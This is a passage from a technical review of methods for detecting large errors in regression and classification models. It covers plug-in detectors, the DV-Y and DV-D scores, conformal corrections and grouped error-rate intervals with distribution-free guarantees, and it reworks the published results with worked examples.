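where Y is the still unknown true value. The left side is the pointwise error probability, and the rule is optimal for the same reason as DOCTOR's ideal detector. The tolerance ε sets how large an error is acceptable, and γ sets how likely a larger one may be before the detector raises an alarm.

The relative error penalizes overestimates less than underestimates, because it divides by the prediction. Predicting 10 when the truth is 5 gives a relative error of 50%, while predicting 5 when the truth is 10 gives 100%.

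Changing the tolerance ε can change which of two inputs is riskier. Suppose the errors at input A are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and those at input B with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If ε = 1, the error's magnitude exceeds ε with probability 84% at A and 62% at B, so A is riskier. Raising ε to 3 makes B riskier, because the probabilities fall to 0.1% at A and 13% at B. Altieri and colleagues therefore treat each tolerance as a separate detection problem.

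If a large error is equally likely at every input, the optimal rule flags either everything or nothing. This happens, for example, when a model has learned the trend perfectly and the noise is equally strong everywhere. The model's error may still exceed ε 30% of the time, but x can't be used to predict when, so every detector has an AUROC of 50%.

### Bias and spread

A prediction can be risky because the target varies a lot or because the model is systematically off. Let σ be the standard deviation of the target at x, and let the bias b be the target's mean minus the prediction. If the target follows a Gaussian distribution, the chance of an absolute error above ε is

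1 − Φ((ε − b)/σ) + Φ((−ε − b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 2, this gives:

| Bias | Standard deviation | Chance of an error above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30.9% |
| 0 | 2 | 31.7% |

A detector that measures only the spread of the target gives the first two predictions the same score, although the second is nearly seven times as likely to be off by more than 2. It also rates the third as much riskier than the second, although their chances of a large error are almost equal.

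Disagreement within an ensemble can also miss bias, because networks that all make the same systematic mistake will agree with each other (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021, *DEUP*). The expected squared error is σ² + b², so it includes both variance and bias. It is 1 for the first prediction in the table and 3.25 for the second.

The simulated example in *Beyond the Norms* does not show how much the bias matters. Its noise and bias are both small near the centre of the data and grow towards the edges, so a detector based on the noise alone would rank most inputs well.

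### Two ways to estimate the probability

Altieri and colleagues put an estimated distribution into the rule in two ways, which serve as the baselines for their own method.

A target-based detector estimates the distribution of Y at each input. If F(y) is the estimated probability that the target is at most y, the chance of an absolute error above ε is

1 − F(f(x) + ε) + F(f(x) − ε).

For the relative error, ε · |f(x)| replaces ε. Suppose the model predicts 10, the tolerance is 2, and the estimated distribution is a Gaussian with mean 11.5 and standard deviation 1. The chance that the target lies above 12 or below 8 is then 30.9%, as in the second row of the table.

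Training this estimator requires only pairs of inputs and targets. It can be trained at the same time as the regression model, and it works for any tolerance. However, the detector can measure the regression model's bias only if the estimator fits the target better than the regression model does. Two networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistake, in which case the detector measures only the spread.

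An error-based detector computes the discrepancy d(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) for every training example, then estimates the distribution of these discrepancies at each input. The estimated chance of an error above ε is one minus the estimated probability of a discrepancy up to ε. The detector needs a trained regression model and has to be retrained for each new one. But the estimator only has to model a single nonnegative number, even if the target has many dimensions.

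In theory the two detectors are equivalent, because the distribution of the target determines that of the error. In practice the error-based detector depends heavily on which data are used to measure the errors it is trained on. Altieri and colleagues reuse the regression model's training set, where the model's errors are usually smaller than on new data. If the model had memorised that set, it would have no errors there, and the detector would learn to predict zero error everywhere. Lahlou and colleagues warn against this and use errors on held-out data when enough is available. Reusing the training set may explain why the error-based detectors usually did worse in Altieri and colleagues' experiments, though they also suspect the way the regression model is used in the training.

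### Four estimators of the distribution

Both kinds of detector need a method for estimating a whole distribution at each input. Altieri and colleagues use four existing ones.

The simplest is the conditional Gaussian. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train a network to output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input by minimising

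½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalises a large variance everywhere, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. Several such networks are trained from different random starting points, and their predictions are merged into one Gaussian. Its variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks predict 10 and 12, each with a variance of 1, the merged Gaussian has a mean of 11 and a variance of 2. Altieri and colleagues average ten networks.

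A Gaussian is a poor fit for absolute errors, which can't be negative. If the signed error is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the absolute error has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.60. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives a 2.3% chance of an absolute error above 2, half the true 4.6%.

Simultaneous quantile regression estimates the quantiles of the target without assuming a particular shape for its distribution. The τ-quantile is the value that the target stays below with probability τ. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) trains a network to predict it with the pinball loss, which multiplies the size of the error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. With τ = 0.9, an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an equal overestimate, so the best prediction is the value with 90%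 of the targets below it. The network takes τ as an extra input and is trained on random values of it, so it learns all the quantiles at once.

The detector then searches for the τ at which the predicted quantile equals f(x) + ε and the τ at which it equals f(x) − ε. True quantiles rise with τ, which is why Altieri and colleagues call this search straightforward, but a network can predict a 0.6-quantile above its 0.7-quantile. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz report that learning all levels together greatly reduces such crossings, but not that it eliminates them. They use the method only for noise in the data and propose a separate score for unfamiliar inputs.

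KNIFE represents the distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it can have several peaks. A network sets the weights, centres and widths for each input. Pichler, Colombo and colleagues designed it to measure entropy in *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* (2022), but they fit it by maximum likelihood, so the density can also be used for detection. Altieri and colleagues use 256 Gaussians. Their smallest dataset has 308 examples, about 277 of them for training, so the mixture has nearly as many Gaussians as training examples. Weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, limits the overfitting this can cause.

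*Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019) presents RIO, which models the signed errors of a frozen network, y − f(x), with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process treats the errors at different inputs as jointly Gaussian, with a strong correlation between similar cases. Two cases are similar if their inputs are close, if the network's predictions for them are close, or both. For a new input, RIO returns an expected error, which estimates the bias, and a variance that is larger far from the training data.

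Qiu and colleagues also correct the prediction by adding the expected error to it. If RIO found the bias of 1.5 in the second row of the table, this correction would reduce the chance of a large error from 30.9% to 4.6%. Correcting a known bias makes more sense than flagging the prediction for it. But RIO assumes the same noise variance at every input, so it can't learn that the target is noisier in some regions than in others. Because RIO models errors directly, Altieri and colleagues use it only for error-based detection.

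### Models that predict the error directly

Another option is to train a second model to predict the size of the error directly, without estimating a distribution. The software package UNIQUE offers this for the absolute, squared and signed error. According to its documentation (*Error Models*), the second model is either a linear model or a random forest, and its inputs can include the original features, the first model's prediction and other uncertainty scores.

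A model trained to predict a regression model's errors estimates the typical error for similar inputs, not the error of one particular prediction. *Euclid preparation. Estimating galaxy physical properties using CatBoost chained regressors with attention* (2025) makes this point about a model trained on errors in the estimated distances and properties of galaxies. That model can't predict the random part of each galaxy's error, so it predicts the usual size of the error for similar galaxies.

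Ranking inputs by their typical error can give a different order from ranking them by the chance that the error exceeds a tolerance ε. Suppose a model is always off by 1.9 at input A, while at input B it is exactly right nine times out of ten and otherwise off by 5. The average squared error is 3.6 at A and 2.5 at B, yet with ε = 2 only B ever produces a bad prediction. The two rankings agree if the error distribution has the same shape at every input and differs only in scale.

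Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, combine a direct error model with the conditional Gaussian. Their second network receives both the input and the frozen model's prediction. It learns only a variance, using the Gaussian loss with the frozen prediction as the mean, so any bias ends up in the variance. For the second row of the table, the ideal variance would be 3.25, which implies a 27% chance of an error above 2. This is much closer to the true 30.9% than the 4.6% that the spread alone would give.

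The method was tested on a model that estimates distances in photographs of rooms. The rank correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the actual error was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks. However, an error model trained only on familiar inputs has little basis for predicting large errors on other inputs, and the method underestimated the errors on mirrored photographs. Its AUROC for telling mirrored from ordinary photographs was 79%, compared with 97% for the ensemble. Adding altered images to the second network's training data improved detection considerably.

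Sometimes the sources of error can be learned separately. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) studies networks that replace part of a nuclear simulation. The simulation uses random sampling, so its results are noisy. The expected squared error is then the network's own squared error plus the variance of the simulation, and the paper trains one additional network for each term. A large first term suggests improving the model, while a large second term suggests running the simulation for longer.

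A classifier's probabilities already imply an expected loss for each input. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove for two classes that a second model can predict the loss better only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the second model can identify. A regression model that outputs one number gives no estimate of its own error. Even if it predicts the mean of the target perfectly, a second model can still learn where the target is noisier.

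### Why a conformal interval does not give the risk at one input

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction f(x) into an interval with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the target. The simplest version sets aside m labelled calibration examples and computes the model's absolute error on each. The half-width q of the interval is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest error, the same rank that *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) gives for a more elaborate version. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The interval f(x) ± q then contains the target with a probability of at least 90% if the new case and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

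But this 90% is an average over all inputs. Suppose the model is unbiased, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. An interval of about ±3.8 covers 90% of the targets overall, but misses almost none in the first half and 20% in the second. The overall coverage therefore does not give the chance of a large error at a particular x. Conformal prediction also finds the width that gives a chosen coverage, whereas the detector needs the coverage at x for a fixed width ε.

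Some conformal intervals vary in width with the input. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), a second model learns the absolute errors, and a conformal step then corrects the intervals. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from predicted lower and upper quantiles and measures how far the calibration targets fall outside them. It then moves both ends by the same amount at every input, using the formula given in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025). The intervals are wider where the noise is stronger, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average across inputs.

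In appendix F, Altieri and colleagues nevertheless build a detector from this method, using a variant that corrects each end of the interval separately. For a given x, they find the coverage level at which the conformal interval runs from f(x) − ε to f(x) + ε. Their score, the estimated chance of a large error, is one minus that level. For example, if the interval runs from 8 to 12, and these are the corrected 1% and 70% quantiles, the coverage level is 69% and the score is 31%. They state that the score has no theoretical guarantee, because it treats an average coverage as if it applied to one input.

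Adding the correction to six plug-in detectors, on eight datasets with three tolerances each, raised the AUROC in 52% of the 144 experiments. Some gains and losses were large. For the error-based quantile detector, the AUROC rose from 59.2% to 76.1% in one test on concrete strength and fell from 89.2% to 76.4% in one on yacht resistance. The results are probably mixed because the correction shifts a given quantile by the same amount at every input. This can fix intervals that are too narrow on average, but it adds no information about which inputs are riskier.

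## Learning a score from pairs of likely errors

A plug-in detector calculates the chance of a large error directly from an estimated distribution, so any flaw in the estimate carries over into the score. Altieri and colleagues mainly propose a method that still uses the estimated distribution but learns from past errors how to turn it into a score. The method adapts Rao's diversity coefficient, the average difference between two independent draws, to the errors a regression model is likely to make.

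For an input x, the detector draws two discrepancies D₁ and D₂ independently from the distribution estimated for x. A function h maps the pair to a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of h over many such pairs:

H(x) = E[h(D₁, D₂) | x].

The detector flags x if H(x) is above a threshold. The function must be symmetric, so that h(u, v) = h(v, u).

### A function that gives the optimal ranking

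An ordinary measure of difference would make a poor score. If h(u, v) were (u − v)², H(x) would be twice the variance of the discrepancy. A model that is always off by 5 would then score 0, while one that is off by 0 or 4 with equal probability would score 8. But with a tolerance of 3, the first model's predictions are always bad, and the second's are bad only half the time.

Altieri and colleagues prove that a different function matches the optimal detector if the distributions are exact:

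h(u, v) = 1{u > ε} · 1{v > ε}.

This equals 1 if both discrepancies exceed the tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. Because the two draws are independent and have the same distribution,

H(x) = P(D₁ > ε | x) · P(D₂ > ε | x) = P_B(x)²,

where P_B(x) is the pointwise error probability. Squaring never changes the order of nonnegative numbers, so H ranks inputs exactly as P_B does. A 20% chance of a large error gives a score of 0.04, and a 50% chance gives 0.25.

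This h isn't really a measure of diversity, since it is highest for two equally large errors. The proof doesn't need pairs either, because the average of 1{u > ε} and 1{v > ε} would give P_B(x) itself. Two independent draws from a known distribution add no information about x beyond what the distribution already gives. Pairs do allow a wider range of scores, including ones based on the variance, which can't be written as the average of a function of a single draw. The paper doesn't compare pairs with a learned function of one draw, so it is unclear whether this wider range helps.

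### Why a learned function can help

Suppose the tolerance is 0.8 and the estimator underestimates every error by half. At input A, the true errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, so the estimated errors lie between 0 and 0.6. At input B, the true errors lie between 0 and 0.6, so the estimated errors lie between 0 and 0.3. The true chance of an error above 0.8 is one third at A and zero at B, but a plug-in detector estimates zero for both and can't rank them. A function h that checks whether both draws exceed 0.4, instead of 0.8, gives A a score of 1/9 and B a score of zero.

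Training can find such a function because it uses labels showing which past predictions were off by more than 0.8. However, h receives only the two discrepancies, not the input x. It can correct a flaw that affects the estimates everywhere, such as the halving in this example, but two inputs with the same estimated distribution always get the same score.

### The two algorithms

Altieri and colleagues call their target-based version DV-Y. It works as follows.

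1. Train the regression model f, and use the same training data to estimate the distribution of the target at each input.
2. Label each training example good if its discrepancy is at most ε, and bad otherwise.
3. For each training input x, draw two lists of targets from the estimated distribution and compute how far each one is from f(x).
4. Pair up the two lists and average h over the pairs to get H(x).
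5. Adjust h to reduce the loss L = ½ · (average H of the good examples) − ½ · (average H of the bad examples), then return to step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 give the score for a new input. The function h is a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units. To make it symmetric, Altieri and colleagues averaged its outputs for (u, v) and (v, u). They used 20,000 random draws to compute each average and trained h for 25 passes over the data. They chose the learning rate that gave the highest AUROC on a validation set with 20% of the data.

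DV-D is the error-based version, so in step 3 it draws discrepancies directly from their estimated distribution instead of targets. The other steps are the same.

Both versions must be retrained for each tolerance because the good and bad labels depend on ε, whereas a target-based plug-in detector does not need this retraining. In the paper's timings on a V100 graphics processor, 25 passes take about half a minute on the smallest dataset and up to 40 minutes on the largest.

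The loss also shows what h tends to learn. Let m_G(u, v) be how often the pair (u, v) occurs among the draws for an average good example, and m_B(u, v) the same for an average bad example. Then

L = ½ · Σ h(u, v) · (m_G(u, v) − m_B(u, v)),

with the sum running over all pairs. The loss is lowest when h is 1 for every pair that is more common among bad examples and 0 for every pair that is more common among good ones. Rel-U's matrix follows a similar principle, since it gives weight to the pairs of classes that are more prominent in wrong answers.

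This function can differ from the one in the proof, even if every estimated distribution is exact. Here is an invented example in which only large errors exceed the tolerance:

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Errors | Chance of a large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | always small | 0% |
| Steady | 5% | always medium | 0% |
| Risky | 20% | medium or large, equally often | 50% |

All the bad examples come from risky inputs, where a quarter of the pairs consist of two medium errors. Among the good examples, such pairs make up only 8%, because most good examples are easy. The loss is therefore lowest if h is 1 for two medium errors. Steady inputs, whose errors never exceed the tolerance, then get the same score as risky ones. The AUROC is 91.7%, compared with 94.4% for the plug-in detector. The proof shows that a suitable h exists, but not that training will find it.

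### Results on eight datasets

The experiments use eight public datasets common in uncertainty research. The targets include the wear of a ship's engine (naval), a power plant's output (power), the position of a simulated robot arm (kin8nm) and Boston house prices. For each of ten random seeds, Altieri and colleagues trained a small neural network on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. They used absolute and relative errors with three tolerances each, which makes 48 settings across the datasets. DV-Y and DV-D each come in three versions, based on the conditional Gaussian, quantile regression or KNIFE. The plug-in baselines use the same estimated distributions, plus an error-based one from RIO.

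The table compares the best plug-in detector with the best DV detector. The AUROCs are for the smallest of the three tolerances, and the last column gives the lowest and highest gain over all six settings of a dataset:

| Dataset | Examples | AUROC, absolute error | AUROC, relative error | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 11,934 | 93.9 → 96.7 | 94.8 → 97.3 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Power | 9,568 | 70.4 → 71.5 | 71.4 → 71.6 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
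| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 78.6 → 78.6 | 76.8 → 77.0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Wine | 4,898 | 94.5 → 95.2 | 82.7 → 84.4 | −10.4 to 1.7 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 73.1 → 74.4 | 71.3 → 72.2 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Energy | 768 | 72.5 → 75.1 | 74.9 → 76.3 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Boston | 506 | 72.8 → 73.7 | 72.2 → 74.0 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Yacht | 308 | 92.4 → 94.3 | 92.7 → 92.1 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The best DV detector wins in 39 of the 48 settings, ties in three and loses in six. Its average gain is 0.8 points. The largest gains are 3.4 points for absolute error (on the naval data) and 3.7 points for relative error (on the Boston data). On the yacht data, it loses by about a point at all three relative tolerances.

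Altieri and colleagues describe the DV detectors as at worst comparable to the baselines or marginally worse, but their main tables omit RIO. In the appendix, RIO reaches an AUROC of 70.0% on the wine data with a relative tolerance of 10%, while the best DV detector reaches 59.6%. Without RIO, the best DV detector would trail by 2.2 points in that setting, and the average gain over all settings would be 1.0 points.

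The high AUROCs on the wine data are probably due to the targets being whole-number quality grades. The smallest absolute tolerance is about a tenth of a grade, so a prediction of 5.5 is bad whatever the true grade is, while a prediction of 6.0 may be good. KNIFE can learn that the targets are always whole numbers, and its target-based plug-in detector has an AUROC of 94.5%. A single Gaussian can't represent this pattern, and the corresponding detector has an AUROC of 56.0%. At this tolerance, the detectors mainly find predictions that fall between two grades, so their AUROCs are weak evidence of how well the model judges wine.

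The paper also reports the share of good predictions that a detector flags when it catches 90% of the bad ones. On the naval data with an absolute tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations of the target, the best DV detector lowers this share from 19% to 9%. About 14 of every 1,000 predictions are bad, and each detector catches 12 or 13 of them. False alarms fall from about 187 to 89, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 6% to 12%.

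On the power data, the improvement hardly matters. At the smallest absolute tolerance, the best DV detector wrongly flags 68% of the good predictions, and the best plug-in detector wrongly flags 69%. About 18% of the predictions flagged by the DV detector are bad, barely more than the 14% among all predictions.

### Which estimates benefit

Comparing the best detectors hides how the gain depends on the estimator. Each version of DV has a plug-in counterpart that uses the same estimated distribution. The two versions and 48 settings give 96 comparisons for each estimator:

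| Estimator | DV has the higher AUROC | Equal | Plug-in has the higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 88 | 3 | 5 |
| KNIFE | 65 | 1 | 30 |
| Conditional Gaussian | 37 | 11 | 48 |

The learned function helps quantile regression almost every time but the conditional Gaussian less than half the time, probably because the quantile network often predicts no errors above ε. On the kin8nm data with the largest absolute tolerance, the error-based plug-in detector with quantile regression had an AUROC of 50.0% in all ten runs, as happens when every input gets the same score. DV-D reached 77.4% with the same estimates, presumably because h could use differences among the smaller errors. A Gaussian gives large errors a nonzero probability, so its plug-in detector can always rank the inputs.

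The paper reports that the largest gain over a counterpart is 18.5 points, but the gain on kin8nm is 27.4 points. These large gains mostly occur where the plug-in detector does badly, and another estimator may do better still. In the same kin8nm test, a target-based plug-in detector with the conditional Gaussian had an AUROC of 86.9%, well above that of the repaired quantile estimates.

The choice of estimator often matters more than the choice between DV and a plug-in detector. On the wine data with the smallest absolute tolerance, DV-Y has an AUROC of 95.2% with KNIFE and 54.0% with the conditional Gaussian. On the naval data, DV-D with quantile regression has the best result (96.7%), while DV-Y with the same type of estimator reaches 79.8%. No estimator is best on every dataset, so a user would have to test several on held-out data.

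The simpler conformal correction sometimes works about as well as DV-D. On the naval data with absolute errors, the corrected error-based plug-in detector with quantile regression had AUROCs of 96.5%, 97.3% and 96.1% at the three tolerances, compared with 96.7%, 97.3% and 96.2% for DV-D. With relative errors, DV-D was clearly better at two of the three tolerances. The kin8nm detector also stayed at chance after the conformal correction.

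### Are the gains larger than the noise?

The paper gives a standard deviation over the ten runs for every AUROC. None of the 39 gains exceeds the larger standard deviation of the two AUROCs compared. This does not rule out real improvements, because the standard deviation measures how much single runs vary, and an average over ten independent runs varies only about a third as much.

The two largest gains differ greatly in size relative to the variation between runs. On the naval data, the AUROC rises from 93.9% to 97.3%, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 1.8 points. If the runs were independent, this gain would be about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On the Boston data, the AUROC rises from 81.9% to 85.6%, with standard deviations of 11.9 and 8.2 points. By the same calculation, this gain is only 0.8 times its standard error. Each Boston test set has about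 51 houses, and about seven of them have bad predictions, so moving one of those seven in the ranking can change the AUROC by several points.

These calculations are rough. The ten runs use different splits of the same dataset, so they aren't fully independent. However, the detectors share those splits, so a small gain could be consistent across them. The differences within each split would show whether it is, but the paper reports only each detector's average and standard deviation.

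The count of 39 wins also overstates the evidence, because the six settings for each dataset use the same examples and neighbouring tolerances label many of the same predictions as bad. When the six settings are averaged for each dataset, DV leads on five (naval, power, concrete, energy and Boston), is about level on kin8nm and yacht, and trails on wine because of the one setting in which RIO does much better.

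Altieri and colleagues choose the best detector on each side after seeing the test results, which adds another uncertainty. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the highest of several noisy AUROCs tends to be above the true value for that method. This bias affects both sides, so it partly cancels in the comparison, but each side still looks better than it would for a user who has to choose one detector in advance.

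### Errors on data the model has already seen

The experiments train h on the regression model's own training data, where errors tend to be too small, so some of h's labels may be misleading. With a tolerance of 1, the algorithm would label an example with a training error of 0.5 as good, even though the error might have been 1.2 if the model had never seen that example.

Reuse can also leave very few bad examples to learn from. On the naval data with the largest relative tolerance, only 0.5% of the test predictions are bad. At that rate, the roughly 10,700 training examples would include about 54 bad ones, and even fewer if the errors are smaller during training. The function h also learns from distributions that the estimator fitted to these same examples, and the estimator may be less accurate on new inputs.

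Cross-fitting avoids much of this problem. The user divides the training data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four, so every example's error comes from a model that wasn't trained on it. This requires five extra training runs. The errors may be slightly too large, because each model is trained on only 80% of the data.

Two detectors follow this approach. *PRISM* (2026), a system that flags and corrects doubtful predictions, trains its error detector on held-out predictions to avoid underestimating errors. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) predicts each sensor's reading from the other sensors and uses five-fold cross-fitting to estimate the normal size of the error. It then trains the final models on all the data. Neither paper tests DV-Y or DV-D, so it is unknown how much cross-fitting would improve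 either one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and later work

All the tests use training and test examples drawn at random from the same dataset, so they don't show how DV behaves on inputs unlike the training data, where large errors may be most likely. Since h has no access to x, it can flag an unfamiliar input only if the estimated distribution for that input resembles those of past bad examples.

Distance from the training data might supply the missing information. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) examines the errors of a model that predicts the number of fungal species in the soil. The 10% of predictions with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total absolute error. These samples tended to be farther from their nearest training examples, with a standardised difference of 0.83. Measuring this distance doesn't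 require the true number of species, so a detector could use it alongside the estimated distribution.

Altieri and colleagues released their code in May 2024, but no independent replication or direct extension of DV-Y or DV-D appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Later papers study the same task with other methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) tests uncertainty scores both for choosing which predictions to accept and for detecting OOD inputs. In the test of choosing predictions, with the logarithmic scoring rule, measures of total uncertainty scored 0.32 to 0.33 and measures of epistemic uncertainty alone scored about 0.40, where lower is better. This fits the idea that a detector of large errors should include every source of error.

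*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) uses disagreement within ensembles to find the largest errors of networks that replace slow chemical simulations. Ensembles of ordinary fully connected networks caught most of the errors above the 99th percentile while flagging few predictions. Ensembles that simulate the chemistry in a compressed internal representation had to flag a much larger share. The same was true for errors above the 90th percentile. Altieri and colleagues used one small fully connected design for all their regression models, so it is unclear whether their gains would carry over to other architectures.

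## Error rates with confidence intervals for groups of similar predictions

The detectors described so far rank predictions, but they give no margin of error for the probability that a particular prediction is wrong. In *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, Sammut (2025) looks for confidence intervals, valid for any data distribution, for the probability that a classifier is wrong on a given input. These intervals are too wide to be useful for single inputs, so Sammut computes them for groups of inputs with similar soft predictions.

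### Why intervals for single inputs stay wide

The method starts from n labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training, each marked right or wrong. A 95% interval must contain the true error probability at least 95% of the time, for every possible distribution. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that the width of such an interval cannot shrink towards zero as n grows if the inputs are continuous, so that no exact input occurs twice. The theorem covers any yes-or-no label, and Sammut applies it to the label "the classifier is wrong".

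Consider two cases. In the first, the classifier has a 2% chance of error on every input. In the second, it has a 20% chance of error on a tenth of the inputs and is always right on the rest. If the two kinds of input are mixed finely enough, the data look the same in both cases, with 2% errors and no visible pattern. A valid interval may miss the true error rate on at most 5% of inputs, so in the second case it must contain 20% for at least half of the risky ones. No method can tell which inputs are risky, so about half of all intervals must contain 20%. Because the data look the same, this also holds in the first case, where the true error rate is 2% everywhere.

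The same argument with other values shows that an error probability s must lie inside the interval with probability at least 1 − 2.5s, for s up to 40%. Integrating this over s gives an average width of at least 20 percentage points. If the chance of error is 5% everywhere, the minimum average width is 50 points. The bound doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more doesn't lower it.

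Digital images are not strictly continuous, because each pixel has one of 256 values, but in practice this makes no difference. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the intervals can shrink only if the number of distinct inputs that make up most of the distribution is well below n², where n is the number of labelled examples. When that number is around n², some inputs start to appear twice in the sample. With 10,000 labelled images, n² is 100 million, and there are far more possible photographs than that.

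### Why smoothness is not an easy way out

Sammut argues that a classifier's error probability usually jumps at its decision boundary. This conflicts with an assumption statisticians often make, that a probability changes smoothly with the input and can therefore be estimated from nearby examples. For example, suppose classes 0 and 1 are equally common, and their inputs are normally distributed around −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier predicts class 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and class 0 for lower inputs. At 0.5, the true probability of class 1 is 73%, so the classifier is wrong 73% of the time just below the boundary and 27% just above it. With two classes, the jump disappears only if the classifier's boundary is the ideal one, where each class has a probability of 50%.

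The jump alone doesn't show that the error probability is hard to estimate, because anyone with the classifier can find its boundary. Sammut also shows that the error probability is as smooth as the label probability within each region, so one could estimate it separately on each side.

The larger obstacle is the number of dimensions. If the function's slope is bounded, Barber gives the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate as proportional to n^(−1/(d + 2)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions. The error falls faster if real images occupy only a lower-dimensional surface, which is a further assumption.

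### Counting errors in groups

Sammut's method estimates one error rate for each group of similar predictions.

1. Run the classifier on a first set of held-out images and sort the entries of each soft prediction from largest to smallest.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the sorted vectors. Each Gaussian defines a group.
3. Assign the examples in a second, labelled set to these groups, and compute the share of errors r in each group.
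4. Give each group the interval r ± √(ln(2/α) / 2N), cut off at 0 and 1.

N is the number of labelled examples in the group, and 1 − α is the coverage. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution. With 500 examples, 10 errors and 95% coverage, the formula gives an error rate of 2% ± 6.1 percentage points, or 0% to 8.1% after the cut-off.

The interval applies to the group's average error rate. In a group with an average of 2%, a tenth of the inputs can still have a 20% chance of error, as in the example above. Sorting the probabilities also discards which class each one belongs to, and Rel-U's weights depend on that information.

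Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, had already used groups in this way for the label probabilities of two-class models. They prove that a model whose scores cover a continuous range can't have intervals that shrink with more data for every distribution. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't guarantee calibration for every distribution, however much data it uses, whereas sorting the scores into finitely many bins can. Temperature scaling gives different scores different outputs, so it never pools them.

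### Narrow groups or tight intervals

Small groups can separate safe predictions from risky ones more finely, but each then has fewer labelled examples. If 10,000 examples are divided evenly, the 95% margins are:

| Groups | Examples in each | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 20 | 500 | ±6.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±13.6 points |

Barber measures the detail lost in large groups as "blur", the average gap between an input's own probability and the average of its group. Using more groups can reduce the blur but widen the intervals. For n examples, Barber's construction uses about √(n / log n) groups, which is 33 when n is 10,000.

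A mixture of Gaussians produces groups of unequal size. For a vision transformer (ViT-Base) on ImageNet, Sammut shows an error rate interval of 38.8% to 84.6% for one group and 0% to 1.3% for another. If these are 95% intervals, the first group had about 35 labelled images and the second at least 10,900. The interval is therefore widest in a group where the classifier is often wrong. Gupta and colleagues discuss choosing bins with about the same number of examples in each.

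A better formula would also narrow the intervals. Hoeffding's margin depends only on N, but an error rate near zero varies much less from sample to sample than one near 50%. For 10 errors in 500, an exact binomial interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%, while Hoeffding's upper limit is 8.1%. Gupta and colleagues use a bound that accounts for the observed variance, which gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points in this example.

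### A detector that may flag too much

The detector flags every input in a group if the upper end of the group's interval is at or above a threshold τ. Sammut calls the detector conservative. If a group's true error rate is at least τ, the detector flags the group with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the labelled examples.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. With τ = 5% and 500 examples per group, the detector flags a group even if it contains no errors, because the upper end of the interval is 6.1%. A system with twenty such groups would accept no predictions, yet the guarantee would still hold. At this threshold, an error-free group needs at least 738 examples to pass, compared with 72 if the interval were an exact binomial one.

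The guarantee also applies to only one group at a time. If 20 groups all have error rates at or above τ, the detector may miss one of them on average. The intervals of Gupta and colleagues are valid for all groups at once. Covering 20 groups raises their margin in the example from 4.2 to 6.6 points. Hoeffding's formula with a similar correction gives 8.2 points.

Certifying one error rate for all accepted predictions together takes fewer labels. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) does this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. The method fixes a list of candidate thresholds, computes an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate for each, and corrects the bounds for trying 315 rules. Among the thresholds with a bound of 5% or less, it then chooses the one that accepts the most predictions.

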